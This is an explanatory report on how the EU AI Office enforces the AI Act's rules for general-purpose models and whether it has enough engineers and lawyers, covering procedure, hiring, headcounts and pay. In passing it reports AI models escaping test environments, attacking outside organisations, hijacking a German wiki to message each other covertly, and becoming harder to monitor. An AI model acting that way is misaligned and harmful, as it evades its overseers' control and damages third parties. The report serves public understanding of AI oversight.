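# Technologists and lawyers on the staff of the EU AI Office and other AI regulators

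## What the AI Office does, and which tasks need engineers or lawyers

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that implements the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Commission set it up in 2024 as a directorate of its digital department. The Office has no separate legal existence. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, makes it a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office's staff prepare a case, and the Commission then takes the decision and defends it in court.

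National authorities enforce much of the Act. The main exception is general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over these models and exercises it through the AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explained. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm these models could cause. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission named the main kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental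 rights. The Office also supervises some finished products, such as AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Critics say the Office has too few staff, and too few engineers, to use that power. Whether they are right depends first on what the work involves.

### The first four months of enforcement

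Before August 2026 the Commission could inspect a model only if the company agreed. In May OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to give access to Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once its powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed", as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports.

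The Office still prefers to talk to providers first. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and kept its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It first used those new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 1 September it announced that it had sent requests to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

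Two incidents made the requests more urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents.

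OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) carried the news on 9 October. More questions followed in November, some of them about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission answered that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing the replies (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

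### One case, from request to fine

This section uses the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiry as an example. Its first step has happened, and the Act sets out what could follow. The Act doesn't assign steps to professions, so the division of labour below is an interpretation of what each article requires.

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, or for any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

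A lawyer can draft most of that, but specifying the information is harder. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. To ask useful questions about this, someone has to know how a model could get out of a test environment, including which network routes and passwords it could use and which logs might miss it. A provider can answer a vague question truthfully without giving any useful information, and it would be hard to fine the company for leaving out something nobody asked for. Someone also has to be able to tell whether the reply describes a working safeguard or only an intended one. Without a lawyer, the request may lack a proper legal basis or ask for more than is "necessary", which would give the company grounds to resist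 it.

Incident reports also need both engineers and lawyers to read them. OpenAI filed one after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the incident dated from the spring and that the Commission would not disclose when it received the report. Lawyers are needed to judge whether the delay was undue, and engineers to judge whether the promised remedies would work.

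Model evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, what harm it could cause and whether its safeguards work. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows the Office to evaluate a model if the information from the first step is insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states are represented. The Commission may then request access to the model, including its source code.

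In July 2026, the Commission adopted procedural rules that set out how far that access can go, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the machines that run it, and the means to inspect and change its state during a test. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would let the company watch the evaluators at work.

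The Commission's decision has to specify the technical means and conditions of access, and may set minimum speeds and volumes. Someone with engineering knowledge must therefore work out how many queries a test of hacking ability takes, and whether the testers need a version of the model without the usual refusals. If nobody on the staff can do this, the evaluators may end up using the same filtered interface as any customer and learn only that the model declines to help, which is weak evidence of what it could do if someone bypassed the filters. Lawyers handle the consultation of the Board, choose the legal ground, and make sure that the request is proportionate and trade secrets are protected. A mistake in this legal work could give the company an argument against whatever the tests find.

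The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a provider to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand risk reduction only where an evaluation has already given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Lawyers therefore cannot justify such an order from documents alone, because someone must first have tested the model well enough to substantiate the concern.

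A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding and then close the matter. A lack of engineers could do the most damage at this stage. If a laboratory promises to put a new monitor on its test environment, staff who cannot tell a strong monitor from a weak one may accept the promise even if the monitor is weak. The procedural rules allow the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if measures prove ineffective, but someone has to notice that the measures aren't working. The lawyer has to word the commitment precisely enough that a breach can be proved.

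In an emergency, the technical and legal work happen together. The July rules let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding of infringement and show an urgent risk of serious damage.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps a provider's fine at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Published accounts often misstate this cap. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at 7%, which is the maximum for practices that the Act bans outright, such as harmfully manipulative systems. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* separates the two correctly. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gave a lower cap of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 applies the same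 cap to those failures too.

Most of the work at this stage is legal. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time in court. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But the Commission must also show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", and whether a provider was negligent in containing an AI agent depends on what a competent laboratory would have done. The company may send outside counsel and outside technical experts to read the Commission's file, mostly unredacted, and the experts will look for a flaw in the test. Commission lawyers would have trouble answering them without an engineer of their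 own.

### The argument for each profession

Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who previously worked at the AI company DeepMind, told Transformer that AI regulators need engineers because AI is newer and more fluid than other regulated technologies and its effects are harder to observe. To set a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which stricter duties apply) or to specify what outsiders must be able to audit, he said, "you need people who understand the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment".

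Law was talking about designing rules, and the EU has already written most of its rules for these models. But his point also applies to enforcement, because so much of the system depends on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised, signatories including the Brussels group The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They say the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Christoph similarly worries about paperwork that satisfies the law but provides no usable safety information.

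One argument for lawyers is that the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, including demands for access and fines, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The first real case may also depend on a legal question that technical tests can't settle, which is whether the Act's exemption for research covers the two break-outs, since both happened during testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cited think it puts the incidents beyond the Act's reach, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. Bloomberg's sources disagree, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption does apply, the Commission can't punish the incidents, however well its engineers investigate them.

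Christoph cites as a precedent the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had years of experience with competition cases and a larger staff than the AI Office. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. The commitments in Article 93 closely resemble a procedure from competition law, so experience with competition cases should transfer. But that experience doesn't guarantee speed, since none of the team's early proceedings led to a fine in the first year.

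Neither argument refutes the other, but a shortage of lawyers would be easier to notice than a shortage of engineers. If the Office makes a legal mistake, the company's counsel will usually point it out. If it asks the wrong technical question or accepts a weak safeguard, the company has no reason to complain, and the Office may close the file without discovering the mistake.

### How far outside experts can stand in

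The Office also draws on outside experts, mainly through the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent members the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and their fields include capability testing, cyberattack risks and the measurement of computing power. Several members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come from outside the EU, so the panel gives the Office access to experts whom the citizenship rule for staff would exclude.

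The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of the members, which means 31 of the 60. Even then, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The panel's most concrete contribution so far has been to the first step of the case above. Its members supplied questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to account for every instance in which a model breached containment, and say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a request, but weaker evidence that they can carry out an investigation,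 because the panel first met in person on 23 November and was then still working out the scope of its initial work.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. It can pick panel members directly, draw on a standing list after an open call, or buy the service through public procurement. Before each appointment it must assess the expert's information security and independence, including any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to the choice. These safeguards are sensible, but they reduce an already small number of candidates, since one way to gain experience with unreleased models is to work with the companies that make them. Christoph already considered the pool of qualified independent evaluators very small.

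ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, offers narrower help. It has a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, a second advisory body with members from industry, academia and civil society, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that Hans de Vries, ENISA's director of operations, told a parliamentary hearing on Mythos in May that the agency was determined to help strengthen security capabilities. Its expertise is fairly relevant to this summer's break-outs. But Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 give it no role in a case, and cyberattacks are only one of the systemic risks on the Office's list.

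The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites proposals for an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office wants to know what qualifications such evaluators need, how long they should stay, which records they should see and what they may publish. It is probably asking because nobody has settled these questions, rather than because it lacks people who know the answers, since it particularly wants to hear from the few who have done such work or are about to. It also asks who should grade the evaluators. One possibility it lists is "a regulator such as the AI Office", which would need engineers on its staff to do the job.

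## Whom the AI Office has hired since 2024

The Commission advertised for technologists nine months before it advertised for lawyers. That alone doesn't show the current makeup of the Office's staff, because many of them already worked for the Commission and didn't apply through an advertisement.

In early 2024 the Commission told member states that the new Office would need about 100 people, 80 from outside the Commission and 20 from its existing staff. Kroet reported this in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, citing the minutes of a meeting where several countries, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. By the launch on 29 May the plan had grown to 140 people, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit (Euronews, 2024). The other 60 were existing Commission staff, according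 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, in its guide for applicants, *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). The planned number of outside recruits had therefore stayed at about 80, and the increase came from assigning 40 more existing Commission staff to the Office.

Most of those 60 people probably had policy backgrounds, though the Commission hasn't published their professions. The Office grew out of an existing AI unit, and its head, Lucilla Sioli, had been an EU official since 1997. Kilian Gross, who took over the compliance unit, had coordinated AI policy in the digital department, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

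### The recruitment calls

The AI Office's first two calls for applications opened on 7 March 2024, for technology specialists and administrative assistants. The Commission wanted research scientists, computer scientists, software and data engineers and hardware specialists, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Applicants needed proven technical experience in AI, and experience in testing models or red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) was a strong advantage. Applications closed on 27 March 2024. Some websites, including Foxxe Labs in *EU AI Act Enters Active Enforcement Phase*, misdate the deadline to 2026, which makes the Office's first recruitment look like a rush before enforcement began.

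The Commission was still filling those posts on 12 December 2024, when it opened two more calls, for legal officers and policy officers. *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (European Commission, 2024) asked for at least three years' experience in EU digital legislation or EU digital policy. Most of the work it described was writing rules and guidance, which made sense eight months before the duties on model providers began. Recruits could join any of five units, including those for robotics and "AI for Societal Good", so the calls were not only for enforcement staff.

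In November 2025 the Office planned to hire another 53 people, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The posts were to cover new duties as well as relieve existing staff. That month the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act that would give the Office more finished products to supervise. The Office was also to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

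The latest call dates from July 2026. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that about 40 contract posts will open during 2027, if the budget allows, mostly in the two units that do most of the enforcement, the compliance unit (A.2) and the safety unit (A.3). The call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but the Commission didn't say how many of each it expects to hire. It also didn't say whether the 40 posts are part of the 53 from the previous November, so adding the two figures could count some posts twice.

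Since 2024, the Commission has moved from seeking lawyers who can draft guidelines towards those who can build a case. Applicants now need hands-on experience of compliance monitoring, audits or investigations, and competition or product safety law counts as well as digital law.

The technical profile has become much broader. The Commission listed ten kinds of technology specialist. Several are clearly engineers or researchers, such as people who train large models, build AI software, attack systems to test their security, or know the chips and data centres that AI runs on. The list also includes social scientists who run surveys and experiments on AI's effects, technical project managers, auditors, forecasters, and experts in a particular danger such as chemical or biological weapons. The Office has good uses for all of them. For example, testing whether a model helps with bioweapons requires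 somebody who can tell a dangerous answer from one that is merely confident, which a software engineer usually can't do. But the number of "technology specialists" doesn't show how many engineers the Office has, because it could fill every technology post without hiring anyone who has trained a model.

Operations specialists would track correspondence with AI companies, chase missed deadlines and organise meetings, while paralegals would manage case files. Both could help a small team a good deal if its engineers and lawyers do this work now, even though neither job adds technical or legal expertise directly.

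### Headcounts since 2024

In December 2024 Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* that the Office had around 85 people, only about 30 of them working specifically on the Act. The total had reached 100 by May 2025, when Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Office planned to reach 140 by the end of that year. In September 2025 Transformer reported a total of more than 125, with another 35 recruits planned by December.

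The most informative figures come from Commission vice-president Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She wrote that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, "the majority of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity". Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in June 2026 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

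In the days before enforcement began on 2 August, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 in the compliance and safety units together.

| Date | Whole Office | Part of the Office | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
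| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 working on the AI Act | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | | Kroet |
| September 2025 | over 125 | 27 technology specialists recruited in two 2024 rounds | Transformer |
| June 2026 | over 140 | over 40 in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | | 36 in the safety unit | The Next Web |
| July 2026 | | 71 in the compliance and safety units together | Politis |

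The Office reached its original target of 140 staff by June 2026, possibly some months late. The 35 extra recruits planned for the end of 2025 would have brought it to about 160. Unless Virkkunen's "more than 140" referred to a much larger number, the Office fell short of that.

Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit conflicts with The Next Web's, and nobody has explained the difference. People may have left between the two counts, or one count may include vacancies or temporary staff that the other leaves out. The compliance unit has 35 people if the safety unit has 36, and 30 or fewer if the safety unit has more than 40. Either way, at least about half of the enforcement staff work in the safety unit, which evaluates models.

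A third number from that week comes from the Associated Press, which reported that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gives no source for the number, and the European Commission press release announcing the start of enforcement contains no staff figure. The 38 can't be recruits from the July call, because applications were open until 8 September. The number may be a garbled version of the safety unit's existing size or of the 40 posts planned for 2027, so it is safer not to add it to any total.

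### How many of the staff are technical

The 27 technology specialists recruited in 2024 equal about 22% of the 125 people who worked at the Office in September 2025. This is a rough measure of the technical share. It may be too low because it leaves out any of the 60 inherited staff with technical training, or too high because it includes any of the 27 who had already left. Transformer found from LinkedIn posts that at least two people had moved that year from the Office to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

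If all 60 inherited staff were still at the Office in September 2025, it had taken on about 65 others, and 27 technology specialists would make up roughly four in ten of those newcomers. That would suggest the Commission recruited technical people at a much higher rate than the overall 22% implies.

Virkkunen's answer implies that at least 21 people in the Office had technical backgrounds in 2026, because a majority of the safety unit did and the unit had just over 40 people. (If the unit had only 36 people, a majority would be 19.) Those 21 people are about 15% of an Office of 140 and about 30% of the 71 enforcement staff. Both percentages are minimums because they assume a bare majority in the safety unit and no technical staff elsewhere. However, "technical background" is a loose description that could cover both a working security researcher and a policy officer with an old computer science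 degree.

No published source appears to give separate numbers for the Office's lawyers and engineers. The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists technology specialists, administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among the staff, but gives no number for any group. Müller's question was a good opportunity to get a breakdown, but Virkkunen's reported answer described only one unit and gave no numbers.

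The claim that lawyers and policy officers make up most of the Office is unproven, though it may be true. Most of the staff are probably not engineers, but that doesn't mean most are lawyers. The rest also include assistants, economists and people who promote AI in robotics, health and public services and have little to do with enforcement. The claim looks weakest for the safety unit, where Virkkunen's answer contradicts it. It is more plausible for the compliance unit, whose 30 to 35 people do mostly legal work, but no breakdown of that unit's staff exists.

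These counts also leave out technical staff elsewhere in the EU institutions. The Future of Life Institute expected the Office to work on model evaluations with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, another Commission service. Virkkunen mentioned support from ENISA for the digital department and its own cybersecurity unit. The time these staff spend on AI Act cases is unknown.

A few of the technical recruits are known by name. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the safety unit's first staff member. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Transformer counted them among the "top technical talent" the Office had attracted. These hires show that the Office can recruit people with relevant experience, but not how many such people it has.

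### Too few people, or the wrong people

One of critics' complaints about the Office is that it has too few staff. In December 2024 Voss wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025, the size that Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act. Seven months after that deadline, the two units had 71. If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, they will have about 111.

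The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That figure isn't directly comparable with Voss's, because the compliance unit also handles other parts of the Act, such as banned practices. Probably fewer than 71 people supervise general-purpose models today, which would leave the office more than 89 short of Pour Demain's target.

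Both targets are judgements about how much work is coming, and they could be too high. But there is fairly good evidence that the Office was understaffed in 2024. Voss pointed out that companies and others had waited months for a template for describing training data, and that the Commission began consulting on banned uses of AI only three months before the bans took effect. In May 2026, he and four other members of the Parliament, from several political groups, warned the Commission that the Office's resources weren't growing in line with its tasks. In October, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the criticism had continued after enforcement began.

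But the delays Voss listed were in writing rules and guidance, which is largely work for lawyers and policy officers. They are evidence of a staff shortage, but hardly of a lack of engineers. Voss asked for expertise in systemic risks, markets and law together.

There is much less evidence for the other complaint, that the Office has the wrong mix of people. Nobody outside the Commission knows the mix, and the 2027 posts could change it a lot. If the two enforcement units start from the minimum of 21 technical staff, giving all 40 new posts to lawyers, paralegals and operations staff would cut the technical share to about 19%. Giving them all to technology specialists would raise it to about 55%. The result will probably be somewhere between the two, but the Commission has not said what split it intends. For anyone who thinks the Office needs more engineers, that split is more useful to ask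 about than the total number of posts.

### The two empty leadership posts

The best evidence for the complaint about the Office's mix of staff is that it struggled to fill its two most technical senior posts. When the Office opened, the only senior posts vacant were head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's source expected an announcement that summer.

About 100 days after the opening, both posts were still vacant, and MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission was looking for the adviser among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel argued against recruiting internally in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They said that the adviser would influence whom the Office hired, and that good scientists would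 be reluctant to join without a well-qualified leader. They thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable AI scientist, and noted that Britain and the United States had hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI for similar bodies.

Their point about recruitment is persuasive, since technical people care about who will judge their work. They offered less support for the claim that nobody inside was qualified, relying mainly on the general scarcity of qualified people. The Commission then looked outside. It advertised the adviser's post in November and December 2024 and received "dozens of applications", an official told Kroet, but it had still not chosen anyone by May 2025. It preferred a European candidate. Two years earlier it had appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a backlash that included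 criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

The Office had neither a lead scientific adviser nor a permanent head of safety while it oversaw the drafting of the code of practice, the voluntary document that explains how companies can meet their duties. Both posts were still empty in September 2025, after those duties had begun.

The safety unit got its head in December 2025, 18 months after the Office opened. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described the new head as having two decades of experience in digital policy. A unit head has to win staff, money and decisions from the rest of the Commission, and an experienced policy official may do that better than a newcomer from a laboratory, though critics who wanted a scientist in the job could reasonably be disappointed. The choice made the scientific adviser's post more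 important, because the unit would have to get its technical judgement from someone other than its head.

More than two years after the Office opened, with enforcement about to begin, the Commission announced Alessandro Abate as the Office's lead scientific adviser. Abate is a professor of verification and control at Oxford and has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. He studies systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous systems and AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification means checking, mathematically where possible, that a system stays within set limits. AI agents that break out of a test environment raise a similar question.

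Abate meets most of what Petropoulos and Reddel asked for. He is an established scientist in a relevant field and comes from outside the institutions. But the career the Commission described is academic, with posts at Stanford, the research institute SRI International and TU Delft. It includes no time at a company that builds the most advanced models, which Petropoulos and Reddel had particularly emphasized. Abate is also on the European Commission's list of Scientific Panel members, so the Office seems to have found its adviser among the outside experts it was already consulting.

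## Pay, contracts and eligibility rules

The Commission hires most of the Office's technology specialists as contract agents, who have fixed-term contracts and a set pay scale. Critics blame these terms and the slow hiring procedure for the Office's trouble finding engineers.

### One engineer's application

Suppose an engineer from Portugal with eight years' experience building and testing AI systems wanted to apply to the July 2026 call. She would have had to fill in the Office's own form by midday on 8 September. She would also have had to register in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, under "function group IV", the band for graduate-level work. The European Commission selects only people in that database, so she could not have been chosen without registering.

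The Office then keeps the forms and searches them whenever a post opens. If she is among the "best matches", she may be invited to EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice tests, an interview, or both. She must pass the tests before the Commission can hire her, but passing doesn't oblige it to offer her a job. The posts will open over the course of 2027, so she will wait nearly four months after the deadline at best, and possibly more than a year.

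The Commission may also postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The European Parliament approved the 2027 budget in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026), but that doesn't settle how many AI Office posts the money will cover.

The engineer must be a citizen of an EU country and work in Brussels. She needs thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. English counts, so most European engineers probably meet the language requirement. Her first contract would last one year, and the Commission could extend it to six years in total. According to EU Employment, an unofficial careers website, the six-year limit is strict at the Commission, although EU agencies can make their contract staff permanent. To stay at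 the Commission longer, she would have to get a different kind of post.

### What the job pays

Basic pay depends on function group, grade and step. In function group IV, people with less than five years' professional experience start in grade 13, those with five to 17 years in grade 14, and those with more than 17 in grade 16, according to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration*, which sets out the same scale for another EU body. Staff move up a step every two years but need a promotion to move up a grade. According to EU Employment, someone who joins with 4.9 years' experience stays in grade 13 after reaching five years.

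The scale therefore rewards years of work rather than skill. A researcher two years out of university who has helped train a leading model would start a grade below a programmer with ten years of routine work. Because the field is young, this probably deters some of the people the Office most wants.

The engineer in the example would start at grade 14, step 1. The *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), which contains the latest pay table, sets her basic pay at €5,034 a month. Because she is moving to Belgium from another country, she also gets an expatriation allowance of 16%. She pays EU tax instead of national income tax. The table below shows her monthly pay if she is single and if she has a spouse and two children.

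| Monthly amount in euros | Single | Married, two children |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | 5,034 | 5,034 |
| Household allowance | – | 342 |
| Child allowance | – | 1,054 |
| Expatriation allowance | 805 | 1,029 |
| Pension contribution (14.1%) | −710 | −710 |
| Health, accident and unemployment insurance | −111 | −111 |
| EU tax and solidarity levy (estimate) | −413 | −193 |
| **Take-home pay** | **about 4,600** | **about 6,450** |

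The totals are approximate because the tax figures are EU Employment's estimates. The totals are close to artificialintelligenceact.eu's examples for the Office's first call in 2024, which were about €4,670 for an experienced newcomer living with a partner and €6,170 for the same person with two young children. The pension rate took effect in July 2026, up from 13.1%, according to the staff union Union Syndicale (2026). The union also expected a pay rise of more than 3% at the end of the year, backdated to July, which would add at least €150 to the engineer's basic pay.

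Before deductions, the single engineer would earn about €70,000 a year, or roughly $83,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025. Transformer found AI Office postings at between $55,000 and $120,000. It was much less precise about the companies, saying that technical workers at top AI companies "can easily earn compensation packages worth seven figures" without naming a company or a job. If that is right, a $1 million package is about 12 times her Commission pay. Even the top of the contract-agent scale, four promotions away, pays only about €112,000 a year before allowances. Most European engineers don't have a million-dollar offer, though, so the gap is smaller for them.

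### What keeps engineers away

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who played a key role in the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can command. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave little room to lure people from private companies. The official pay table supports both men on the size of the gap. How many engineers stay away because of it is harder to show, since there seems to be no survey of people who turned the Office down. *EU Civil service* (2024), a European Court of Auditors report on the wider civil service, found that the EU institutions struggled to attract certain professions and nationalities, but that nobody had comprehensively analysed why.

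Some researchers accepted the pay, including Simon Möller, who came from Google, so hiring at this pay is possible. Some people presumably value the chance to enforce the law more than the money. But there is no record of the people who never applied, so we can't conclude from these hires that low pay does no harm.

There is better evidence that hiring is slow. For the call that closed in March 2024, interviews were expected to run from late spring to autumn, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Commission was still filling the posts that December. The timetable for the 2026 call could be longer still. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. He gave no numbers, and there seems to be no other source for the claim, but it is easy to believe, since an engineer with several offers has little reason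 to wait a year for a one-year contract. The Commission could probably shorten the wait without changing any law by testing and interviewing the best candidates before the posts open.

The citizenship rule shrinks the pool of candidates, though nobody has measured by how much. It excludes British, American and Indian researchers, even those who live in Paris or Berlin. The claim that the Office must also balance nationalities is weaker. Baneth doubted that there was a fixed requirement and thought "an implicit political desire" for a mix more likely. A job notice for the Office's compliance unit, in the European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2025), fits his description. It encourages applicants from 15 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but promises to recruit on merit and reserves no posts for any nationality. Transformer reported that the pressure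 for balance had slowed the Office's hiring, but gave no example.

Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, thinks the Office would struggle even if it could hire more people, because "the pool of European nationality AI talent is very small". She said that sought-after Europeans often moved to the United States for higher pay or chose cities such as London, Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona over Brussels. This is one specialist's judgement, but it is consistent with general EU recruitment figures. Few German, Dutch, Finnish and other Nordic graduates entered the latest EU recruitment competition, according to Euronews' *Why are Northern Europeans snubbing EPSO and the EU institutions?* (2026), which pointed to stronger job markets at home. Those figures cover graduates of all kinds, so they show that Brussels has trouble attracting people from several rich countries, but not that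 it has more trouble attracting engineers.

### Whether the same terms deter lawyers less

If the terms put off engineers more than lawyers, the Office could end up with too many lawyers without anyone planning it. There seem to be no published figures on applications or refusals by profession, so any such effect has to be inferred from several indirect signs.

McNamara says the salaries are good by the standards of most other sectors, and demand for EU jobs in general is high. About 170,000 people applied for 1,500 entry-level posts in the EU institutions in 2026, or more than 110 per post, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«المفوضية الأوروبية».. جهة مرموقة بحوافز مالية وضغوط عمل خاصة* (2026). The pay clearly doesn't deter generalists. The European Commission's 2026 call is also stricter with lawyers than with technologists. A legal officer needs a law degree and two or three years' experience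 in specified fields of law, while technology specialists need no minimum number of years. If the Commission expected plenty of engineers to apply, it could set stricter requirements for them too.

The rules on citizenship and location probably also matter less to lawyers than to technologists. Most people who practise EU law are EU citizens, and much of the work is in Brussels. People who can test an advanced AI model come from all over the world, and few of their employers are in Belgium.

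The terms probably favour lawyers over technologists, but the advantage is smaller for the experienced lawyers the Office now wants. A competition lawyer at a large Brussels firm might also have to take a big pay cut. The European Court of Auditors listed both digital policy and IT specialists among the people the institutions find hard to attract, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors warns against risk of excessive use*.

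### What the staff rules would allow

The Commission could hire non-Europeans without a new law. When it defended Fiona Scott Morton's appointment as chief competition economist in 2023, it argued that EU rules let the institutions employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, if the service needs them. The appointment still failed. As Kroet explained, opponents objected that the job would have given an American a say in fines on the big American technology companies.

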